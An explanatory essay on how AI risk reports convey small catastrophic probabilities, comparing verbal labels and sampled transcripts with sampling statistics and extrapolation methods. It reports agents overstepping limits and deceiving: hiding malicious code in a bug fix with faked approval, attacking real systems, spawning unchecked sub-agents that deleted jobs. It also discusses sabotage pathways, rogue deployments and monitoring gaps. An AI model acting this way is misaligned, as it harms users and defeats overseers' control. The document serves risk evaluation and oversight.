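# Reporting Small Probabilities of Catastrophic AI Failure: Sampled Outcomes or Summary Statistics

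## Two ways to report a small risk from an AI system

Some AI failures are very unlikely but would do great harm. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators have to report these risks to decision-makers. They can summarize the risk in a word or a number, or show results one at a time.

Suppose an official must decide whether a company may deploy a model that handles payments for other businesses, and she worries that it will send a large transfer to a fraudster. The company can send her a one-line summary, "1 failure in 10,000 tasks", or a stack of transcripts recording what the model did in its tests. If the company chose the transcripts at random and she reads a hundred of them, there is about a 99% chance that she won't see the failure. If the company chose the transcripts its staff found most alarming, she may see little else. All three reports describe the same model and none contains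 a lie, but a long line of psychological research gives reason to doubt that she would reach the same decision from each.

### The documents and what goes into them

Readers mostly get this kind of information from model cards and risk reports. Developers publish a model card, which many call a system card, with a model to describe its abilities, tests and known failures. In a risk report, a developer or evaluator makes a case for how large the catastrophic risks from a developer's models are. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary rulebook of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides for a risk report every three to six months. In each report the company must set out the routes to catastrophe that it considers, its test results and safeguards, the risk that remains with those safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and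 a designated officer, who are the company's counterparts to the government official in the example, then decide on any deployment plans that depend on the report.

A report on a small risk from an AI system can contain both summary statistics and sampled outcomes. A summary statistic is a word, number, range or table that condenses many possible outcomes, such as "very low" or "1 in 10,000". A sampled outcome is a single result shown to the reader without being summarized, such as one transcript from a test or one run of a simulation.

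Anthropic defines a transcript as the complete record of a trial, including the model's outputs, reasoning and tool calls (commands it sends to other software). It distinguishes this record from the state of the world at the end of the trial. An agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation, so a reader of transcripts also needs to know how each task actually ended.

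In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes a study it ran in which agents built on nine models made 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. The institute mostly reports average pass rates, the share of attempts that succeed, but its staff found behaviour in the transcripts that could not be inferred from a pass rate. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered the provider's policy filter in 30%. Refusal and inability both lower the pass rate, but they have quite different implications for safety.

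How the evaluator chooses transcripts also matters. Random transcripts are drawn by chance from all those the tests produced, so on average they include failures at the true rate. Selected transcripts are chosen because they show something notable, usually a failure. An evaluator can also build a failure-enriched sample, which deliberately overrepresents failures and is presented with the true rate.

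### Failure rates and catastrophe probabilities

"1 failure in 10,000 tasks" is a failure rate, the share of queries or tasks on which a model shows a given bad behaviour. An evaluator can in principle measure it, given enough tasks and a reliable way to recognise the behaviour.

Even a countable rate needs a unit. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, compare the event "this interaction causes harm" with the event "some interaction causes harm during the year". A single interaction may be very unlikely to do harm while a harmful year is likely, because the risk accumulates over every user and every day. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is

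1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over a test of 1,000 tasks, 63% over 10,000 tasks and near certainty over a million, where the expected number of failures is 100. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a more general version of this calculation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where every query has its own probability of failure. They note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Before calling 1 in 10,000 small, the official should therefore ask how many tasks the model will perform.

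A catastrophe probability, by contrast, is someone's judgment of the chance that a large one-off harm will occur, such as a group using the model to make a biological weapon. No one can calculate it from past cases when there are none. Gasiola and colleagues explain that a frequentist may assign zero probability to an event that has never occurred in the data, while a Bayesian starts with a prior belief and ends up above zero. They add that a company using the frequentist approach has a reason to collect less data, since any harm it never observes then counts as no risk.

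Evaluators can sample the precursors of a catastrophe, for example by recording how often a model tries to get round its monitors or gives useful answers about dangerous chemistry. But the transcript of a precursor covers only one step towards a catastrophe. Anthropic's policy is concerned with sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe", and no test transcript could contain that catastrophe, so someone has to judge the remaining steps. The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* recounts how the company made this judgement in August 2026 for misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend. Staff split the expected harm into several kinds, factored each into a product of three terms, and graded most of the terms in words such as "low" or "somewhat low". Much of the reasoning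 was that staff had not seen severe covert misbehaviour and thought their monitoring would have caught it, so they judged it unlikely.

Reports often state such a judgement in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its grade for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader cannot tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

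The other option is to sample a model of the risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) build such models for AI-assisted cyberattacks. They write out an attack as a sequence of steps. Experts then estimate how many groups would attempt it, how often each would try in a year, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a success would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups each make five attempts a year, each of the attack's four steps has a one in ten chance of succeeding, and a successful attack does $1 billion in damage. Each of the 100 attempts a year then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, which gives 0.01 expected successes and an expected loss of $10 million a year. If each step had a one in five chance instead, the expected loss would be 16 times as high, at $160 million.

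Since experts are unsure of all these inputs, Murray and colleagues ask them for ranges. A computer draws a value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). Each run is a sampled outcome based on what the experts believe, so more runs don't add to what they know. The runs also cover only scenarios that somebody thought to write down. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies the term "radical uncertainty" to frontier AI because there may be relevant events that nobody has thought of yet.

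### Expected loss, and what it means to overweight a risk

The usual standard for judging whether a reaction to a small risk is excessive or insufficient is expected loss, which is the probability of each possible harm multiplied by its severity, summed over all the harms. Gasiola and colleagues write this as Σ P(E) × s(E), where E is a possible harm.

Suppose a deployment has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $50 million loss, and a safeguard would remove that risk. The expected loss is $5,000, so an official who goes by expected loss would require the safeguard at any price up to $5,000. If she would require it at prices up to $20,000, she overweights the loss, which means she chooses as if it were more likely than it is, in this case 1 in 2,500 ($20,000 divided by $50 million). If she would require it only at prices up to $1,000, she underweights the loss, acting as if its probability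 were 1 in 50,000.

She may remember the figure of "1 in 10,000" correctly and still insist on the $20,000 safeguard. Hertwig and Erev (2009), in *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, treat overestimating a rare event's probability and overweighting the event as separate processes, either of which can increase its impact on a choice. A correction is enough for an official who misremembers the figure as 1 in 1,000 and therefore accepts a price of $50,000, but repeating the figure won't help an official who already knows it.

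In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) proposed a theory of choice that replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which can exceed the probabilities themselves when those are low. An economist might instead explain the $20,000 by supposing that a large loss hurts more than in proportion to its size. Kahneman and Tversky supposed that each further dollar of loss usually hurts a little less, so in their theory the overpayment comes from the decision weight. A single choice is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

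Psychologists who study sampling speak of weights in an "as-if" sense. In *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, Hertwig and Wulff (2021) measure these weights against the objective probability of an event, not against how often a person saw it happen. By this measure, an official who reads a hundred random transcripts, finds no failure and refuses to pay for any safeguard has underweighted the risk, though she may have reasoned sensibly from what she saw. The cause is sampling error, the difference between the frequency in a sample and the true probability. The measure is less reliable for the probability of a catastrophe, because nobody knows the true value. One can only compare the reader's choice with the report writers' estimate, and if they wrote "low", there is no number to compare it with.

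Expected loss also has problems as a decision rule. Under it, an extreme harm can count as a minimal risk if its probability is small enough, a gap that Gasiola and colleagues say some may object to. As they read the EU's AI Act, severity is considered first and probability only afterwards. The calculation fails for the most extreme harms. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of an existential catastrophe, whose severity appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would outweigh everything else. As an alternative, the paper offers the standard from British safety regulation that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable".

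An official may therefore have good reasons to spend more than $5,000. But it would be hard for her to justify spending $20,000 after reading the summary statistic and $1,000 after reading transcripts from the same model. Expected loss is a useful fixed baseline for measuring that difference, whether or not it is a good rule for deployment.

### Why neither format is neutral

Psychologists have found that people who read the odds of a rare event tend to choose as if it were more likely than it is, while people who learn the same odds by sampling outcomes tend to choose as if it were less likely. They call this difference the description–experience gap.

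Hertwig and Wulff call description and experience "powerful but imperfect teachers" of risk. The writer of a description chooses the unit, the wording and which events to mention, and naming an event can give it more weight in the reader's mind. But a description can cover events that have never happened, which is indispensable for an AI catastrophe. Experience comes without a stated probability, but it is always a sample, and a small sample will usually miss a rare event. Hertwig and Erev also suggest that a single-event probability and a sequence of events could trigger different methods of reasoning.

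A stack of transcripts does not fit neatly into either category. Hertwig and Wulff count written words as descriptions, so each transcript is a description by their definition, and the official who reads it loses no money when a payment is misdirected. But like a person who samples, she sees results one after another and has to judge the odds herself. Hertwig and Wulff consider it an open question how far second-hand experience works like first-hand experience, and findings about people who draw the outcomes themselves may apply only partly to people who read about them.

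## How current AI risk reports state small risks and show transcripts

Published AI risk reports mostly state the risk in words, alongside test results and a few incidents that staff picked out. Anthropic has published a series of these reports since October 2025, and their wording shows how one developer describes a small risk that it believes is growing.

### From "very low" to "low"

Bowman and colleagues wrote the first report as a pilot. It covered sabotage, by which they meant misaligned actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the announcement, they called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In the report, Anthropic (2025) used both "not completely negligible" and "not negligible", so the qualifier doesn't seem to have had a fixed meaning. The staff chose the title "risk report" because they were not arguing that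 the risk fell below any preset level.

In February 2026 the company widened the exercise to four kinds of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a table that rates each one:

- sabotage by AI models: "very low but not negligible"
- automated research that speeds up technology dangerously: "very low"
- help for individuals or small groups seeking chemical or biological weapons: "very low but not negligible"
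- help for better-resourced teams developing new weapons of this kind: "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"

The table rated the risk of sabotage "very low" and the risk from new weapons "low", but directly below it Anthropic wrote that risks were "low" for all four.

Anthropic used the label "very low" again in April, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. The update described the risk from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models", according to a passage quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Evidently the risk could rise enough for the company to notice and report the increase, yet still be called "very low".

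In August, Anthropic raised its label for misalignment risk to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity tests, but added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes this passage and concludes that the company was responding to uncertainty rather than new evidence. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts more weight on the incidents, especially a test that the AI Security Institute ran in late July. The institute had deliberately removed the models' normal safeguards and given them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, a model acted against real targets. In the worst case, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used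 a second account to fake approval for it.

Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of that test when it published. It knew something serious had happened but not how much to change its estimate, and it seems to have raised the estimate one step as a precaution. Readers can't tell from a single word whether an estimate is higher or only less certain. With a range, Anthropic could have left the lower end where it was and raised the upper end.

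A label can also be wrong when it is published. In August, Anthropic revised its February rating for the less sophisticated chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". It had discovered that for eleven months from May 2025, the filters that block dangerous biology had been off when its models answered contractors who supply human feedback. According to the blog post, this covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. A later search flagged 62 transcripts, excluding those from authorised attempts to break the safeguards, and staff found no worrying misuse in them. The February label relied on a mistaken assumption about safeguards that readers had no way to check.

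### Eight pathways and a product of words

To rate the risk of sabotage, Anthropic lists eight pathways by which a misaligned model could help cause a catastrophe. In two of them, the model undermines safety research, by doing slightly worse work on many tasks or by sabotaging a few important ones. In another two, it helps later models by hiding backdoors in code or by poisoning the data on which the company trains a successor. A model could also escape control by copying itself to outside computers or by running unnoticed on the company's own. In the last two pathways, it interferes with research at other AI developers or with the decisions of major governments.

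Each pathway is an intermediate step that stops short of a catastrophe. Anthropic says it found these steps more productive to study, and expects that the overwhelming majority of the risk would have to pass through one of them or something similar.

For each pathway, the February report grades how often the model would have to misbehave, how complex the hardest actions would be, and whether each defence is weak, moderate or strong. Doing slightly poor work on many tasks, for example, takes only simple actions, but a great many of them. Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of inclination to do this as a strong defence, and its own monitoring as a weak one. For a model running unnoticed on the company's computers, the summary table rates lack of inclination as only a moderate defence and monitoring as a weak one. These grades show the official where the defences are weakest, which the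 phrase "very low" does not. But the table gives no likelihood for any pathway.

In August the company kept the eight pathways and applied its product of three terms to the misalignment that could arise naturally and act through them. For each of three kinds, the expected harm was

chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

The grades were:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if it does | Share not prevented |
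|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | high (staff have seen it) | low | low |
| Unknown, across many situations | very low | no grade | somewhat low |
| Unknown, in particular situations only | low, for chance and harm together | (included at left) | low |

The formula is sound, but using it requires numbers rather than words like "low". In the bottom row, with harm measured as a fraction of a full catastrophe, low times low is 1% if "low" means 10%, and 0.01% if it means 1%. For a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion in the first case and $100 million in the second. Anthropic's wording fits both, yet a regulator might reasonably halt a deployment over the larger figure and let it go ahead with the smaller one.

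Verbal risk ratings are also hard to add. The total has to include deliberately engineered misalignment, which Anthropic rated "low". The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the total must therefore be at least "low", because a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Perhaps the company meant only the naturally arising part, or made a mistake. If each rating had come with a number, readers could have settled the question with simple arithmetic.

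thezvi also doubts that the eight pathways can stand in for all the others. If a company designs its defences around eight scenarios and then shows that they hold in those eight, it has learned little about a ninth. The list would be better evidence if it resembled a held-out test set, meaning cases that the designers had not seen while they worked. This is right as a criticism of the inference, though it is no argument against publishing the list, since without it nobody outside could have named what was missing.

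### Whether any label has a number

Neither the executive summary of the February report nor its overall assessment of sabotage gives a probability or range for any label. Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, which it explains in a footnote as a proportional increase of 50% or more. But it doesn't state the baseline likelihood. If the baseline is 1%, a 50% increase would add half a percentage point, and if it is 10%, five points.

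In the pilot report, Anthropic explained the missing numbers by saying it did not think its staff understood the pathways well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". In August it gave a similar reason for automated research, where it had no consensus on a specific likelihood. This is a fair objection to giving a single figure, a weaker objection to giving a range, and no objection to publishing the staff's lowest and highest estimates.

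Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not require a numerical estimate. Yet on its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes risk reports as documents that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The Next Web even calls the misalignment rating a "number". thezvi read the same evidence and would have been inclined to call the risk "medium", and he observes that without strict definitions of the grades the conclusion will be "kind of vibey". He and Anthropic may therefore disagree about how large the risk is, or only about which word describes it.

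### METR's verdicts and its catalogue of incidents

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. METR and an internal team both agreed with the risk level stated in the pilot report, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Their agreement is only weak confirmation, because the label for that risk level covers a wide range of probabilities.

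In May 2026, METR published a review of the February report's section on automated research, in an original and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences between them. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers try to mark where nonpublic evidence influenced their conclusions, which helps readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

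METR also wrote its own risk report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored them. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

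The distinction between starting a rogue deployment and keeping it going is useful because it helps companies judge roughly how strong a response would suffice. The word "plausibly" is less useful because it does little more than rule out impossibility. It could describe a 1% or a 0.01% chance of a small rogue deployment in any month. The first comes to about 11% over a year, which a company would want to prepare for, and the second comes to about 0.12%.

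METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 occasions on which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Each scale has four tiers, defined by the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the task, and the highest covers resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. An AI grader then ranks the incidents within each tier. In 25 of the 44 incidents the agent both overreached and deceived, and in five it took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence.

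METR selected these cases and explains how. Eighteen come from its own tests, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept those that looked most interesting in a quick review. Another 24 come from public documents, and companies supplied the remaining two anonymously. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from the catalogue, because it includes only selected cases and doesn't count the tasks that agents completed honestly. METR adds that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

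The mix of public cases also depends on which companies publish their failures. Of the 24 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, three from an OpenAI blog post, and none from Google or Meta documents. An official who compared companies by number of incidents would rank Anthropic as the most dangerous, but it may just have described more of its failures in enough detail for METR to include them.

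### Transcripts and their missing denominators

Some reports include transcripts. The pilot's appendix has transcripts from an automated auditor, an AI system that probes another model for bad behaviour, along with the auditor's instructions. Anthropic later released the transcript of one cybersecurity incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during an exercise. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When staff edited the transcript to make it plainer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions.

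The transcript, unlike a failure rate, lets an outside researcher check Anthropic's reading of the model's reasoning and repeat the experiment with other edits. But a single transcript doesn't show how often such conduct occurs, and the frequency of similar conduct varies enormously with the conditions. thezvi reports that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one of Anthropic's evaluations, and that they hacked real websites in three of these cases, or about 1 in 47,000. In the AI Security Institute's exercise, with safeguards removed, similar conduct occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or about 1 in 12. The two tests differed in their tasks, models and definitions, so the rates aren't comparable as measures of one risk. A reader who saw a transcript from either test without a count could easily misjudge the frequency by a factor of thousands.

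Some incidents leave no transcript, so even a random sample of a company's stored transcripts would miss them. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one such case. An employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor automatically monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that this agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm it.

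The blogger considers the risk labels the least interesting part of the August report and the incident accounts the most useful, because the accounts contain specific claims that someone could prove false. This is surely right for an engineer looking for weaknesses. But an official deciding on a deployment also needs to know how likely another incident is, and she can't learn that from an account of the previous one.

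### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google, and the EU's rules

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have built their safety frameworks around capability thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines "high" and "critical" levels of dangerous ability, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels". According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. These labels are better than "low" in that they have written definitions an evaluator can test a model against. But they describe what a model could do, not the chance that anyone will be harmed. "Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and would be true whether a model had a 5% or a 60% chance of having the ability.

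The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, has rules for both formats. Measure 3.4 requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk but lets them do so in numbers or words, so a company could satisfy it with a grade like Anthropic's.

The Code is stricter about transcripts than Anthropic's own policy, which doesn't include them in its list of what a risk report must contain. Under Measure 7.3, a developer must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the EU's AI Office asks. It must also supply any trajectories, or full transcripts, that materially inform the understanding of a risk. Five random samples would almost never include a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. The developer sends this material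 to the AI Office in a confidential report, so the public may not see it.

### What redaction removes

Anthropic allows itself to redact a risk report for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, and says that other reasons are possible. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly. In the February report, one appendix contains only the heading "[Appendix redacted]", and a footnote records that Anthropic removed material to protect intellectual property. In the section on automated research, METR saw five further passages that are not in the public version.

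The August redactions bear more directly on the size of the risk. Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring of internal AI use has gaps and that there are simple ways to disable it, but described these weaknesses only in the unredacted version. According to the blog post, it wanted to keep the descriptions out of search indexes and training data, where a future model might learn of them. The company also listed ten controls that protect its models from theft and redacted the caveats on six, without identifying which. These redactions are reasonable, because publishing a weakness can increase the risk that the report is meant to describe. But they leave the public with the label and the general argument for it, without some of the most specific reasons for doubt.

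Withholding sensitive details would weaken a numerical estimate less than it weakens an argument. Anthropic could publish its estimate of the chance that monitoring misses a sabotage attempt without explaining how a model might evade monitoring. Outsiders could not check the figure, but they could see how much weight Anthropic had given the undisclosed weaknesses.

METR's report has different gaps. METR let companies redact or anonymize private information, and noted these changes only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that this removed several interesting details supporting its main claims. Companies could also withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, so readers can't know whether one with worse results did. METR depends on good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly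 defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

Outside review is the main check on what a developer leaves out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers see a nearly complete version and say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether any were material to their disagreements with the company. The policy requires this review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated research and the redactions prevent the public from meaningfully assessing the report's conclusions. Anthropic judged in August that its models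 had not crossed that threshold. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, could have requested a review anyway, but thezvi notes that it had not.

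## What a sample of outputs can reveal about a rare failure

If the model fails rarely, the five random transcripts that satisfy the EU's Code of Practice will almost always show no failures, and so would fifty. A short calculation gives the number the official would need.

### The chance of seeing a failure

If the model fails on a share p of test tasks, the official's chance of seeing at least one failure in n random transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where (1 − p)^n is the chance that all n transcripts contain no failures. The same formula gives the chance of at least one failure in n tasks.

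| Failure rate | Chance with 5 transcripts | With 100 | With 1,000 | Transcripts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 63% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 1% | 9.5% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.01% | 0.1% | about 3 million |

The last column is the value of n for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a payments model that fails once in 10,000 tasks, a 95% chance of finding at least one failure requires about 30,000 transcripts, more than anyone is likely to read.

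The official can also solve the same equation for the highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of five clean transcripts, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. At 95% confidence, then, five clean transcripts are compatible with a model that fails on almost half its tasks. This doesn't make such a rate likely, and she may have other good reasons to expect a much lower one, but the five transcripts add very little to those reasons.

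When a larger sample of n outputs contains no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), language models translated English descriptions into an engineering design language and corrected their output until it passed a checker. All 604 cases eventually passed, but by this limit the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million.

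Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than finding one failure. The standard error of an observed rate, roughly its typical sampling error, is √(p(1 − p)/n). In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that an evaluator needs about 10 million samples to measure a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error one-tenth of that rate. By the 3/p rule, 300,000 samples would probably be enough to find one failure. The extra precision matters when comparing models. On one kind of school maths problem, Kim and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.025% for one model and 0.061%, more than twice as high, for another. At those rates, an official who read 1,000 random transcripts from each model would have a 42% chance of seeing no failures from either.

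### Most readers see too few failures, and a few see far too many

If 100 officials each read 20 random transcripts from a model that fails 1% of the time, about 82 will see no failures. Sixteen or seventeen will see exactly one, which is a rate of 5%, and one or two will see more. None of them can observe the true rate, because 20 transcripts can only show 0%, 5%, 10% and so on. The sampling is fair, since the average over all 100 officials is still about 1%. But a deployment decision usually depends on one official or a small committee, who never see that average.

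Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, explain this lopsidedness with the skewness of the binomial distribution, which describes how many failures turn up in N independent draws:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(N p (1 − p)).

A skewness of zero means high and low counts balance. A positive value means most samples contain few failures and a small number contain many. For samples of 20 transcripts, the skewness is 2.2 at a 1% failure rate and about 22 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. With 2,000 transcripts at the 1% rate, it falls to 0.22.

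People who choose their own sample size tend to stop early. Wulff and colleagues pooled experiments in which participants could draw outcomes from two gambles for as long as they liked before choosing one. The median was 20 draws across both gambles. In 36% of trials, participants did not see every possible outcome, and the frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities in only 1% of trials.

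Wulff and colleagues write that with any finite sample, a majority of people will see rare outcomes less often than expected. This is slightly too strong. If each reader sees a random sample of 100 transcripts and the failure rate is 1%, 37% of readers see no failures, 37% see exactly one, which matches the true rate, and 26% see two or more. More readers see too few failures than too many, but those who see too few are not a majority.

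All these figures assume that the transcripts come from the full range of tasks. If they don't, even a large sample can reveal little about rare failures, because failures often cluster on a few inputs. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each maths problem by changing the names and numbers in it. For each of the three models they tested, they found a problem in which a single value accounted for more than 80% of the failures. For example, one model could handle a question about a juggler's golf balls, but not when two-sevenths of the balls were blue.

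Suppose the payments model handles the same number of transfers in each of 100 currencies, fails on a tenth of transfers in one currency, and never fails in the others. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%. An official who reads 1,000 transcripts drawn at random from all the currencies has a 63% chance of seeing a failure. If the company instead picks one currency at random and sends her 1,000 transcripts from it, her chance falls to 1%. If it happened to pick the currency with the failures, she would see about 100 of them and conclude that the model was useless. She needs to know how many different situations the sample covers as well as how many transcripts it contains.

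### The same rate in deployment

A failure that occurs once in a million queries has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000, so the test will almost certainly miss it. Over a billion queries in deployment, the same failure will occur about 1,000 times. If failures are independent, the actual count will usually fall within about 60 of that number.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman and Gillman (2026) expect events that nobody observed during development to become prominent in deployment for this reason. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would have a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100.

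An expected count is easy to confuse with a probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful output as n × p, the number of queries times the chance of harm from each, which here equals 1. This approximation works only when n × p is much smaller than 1. The average is one harmful output a day, but some days have two or three and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

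Once the official knows the rate, they can easily multiply it by the number of queries. But measuring a rate of one in a million by plain sampling takes too many samples to be practical, so researchers have looked for other ways to estimate it.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test normally records only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues also measure how close it came. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the bad behaviour. A single transcript may show the model refusing a request for dangerous chemistry, but not that it has a 1% chance of giving useful instructions the next time.

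Their forecast has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability q of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000, either by sampling many answers to each or by reading off the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer.
2. Convert each q to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which rises as q rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of S, the share of queries that score higher. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions these points lie close to a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
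4. Extend the line until S equals 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, the score that the worst query in deployment should roughly reach. Converting it back gives that query's elicitation probability.

In an invented example, one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1%. These correspond to scores of about −2 and −1.5, so the score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of queries. Two more such increases, to 100,000 queries, bring the score to −0.5, which converts back to a probability of 19%. The company would forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about once in five attempts, even though the worst query in its test would produce it about once in 90.

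Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, all of which are now old. They had an AI write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give a developer false reassurance.

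The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Most of the large errors were on tiny probabilities, and in absolute terms the errors averaged less than two percentage points. The probabilities were so small partly because most of the tests measured the chance of one exact sentence, so the same information in other words didn't count. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5, but this experiment used a shorter extrapolation, to at most 10,000 queries.

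Jones and colleagues also tested the method on misaligned actions. They wrote about 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model various jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as resisting a shutdown. On single questions, the forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were off by five percentage points on average. But they acknowledge that choosing between options A and B is very different from acting as an agent with access to a company's computers.

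Schwarzer and Niekum state two assumptions behind the method. The line has to stay straight all the way to the scale of the deployment, and the test set has to include the kinds of queries that will turn out worst. If the test set lacks a rare and dangerous kind of query, the line describes only the other kinds, and the forecast will probably be too low. They checked this on toxic prompts from real chatbot users, scoring each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

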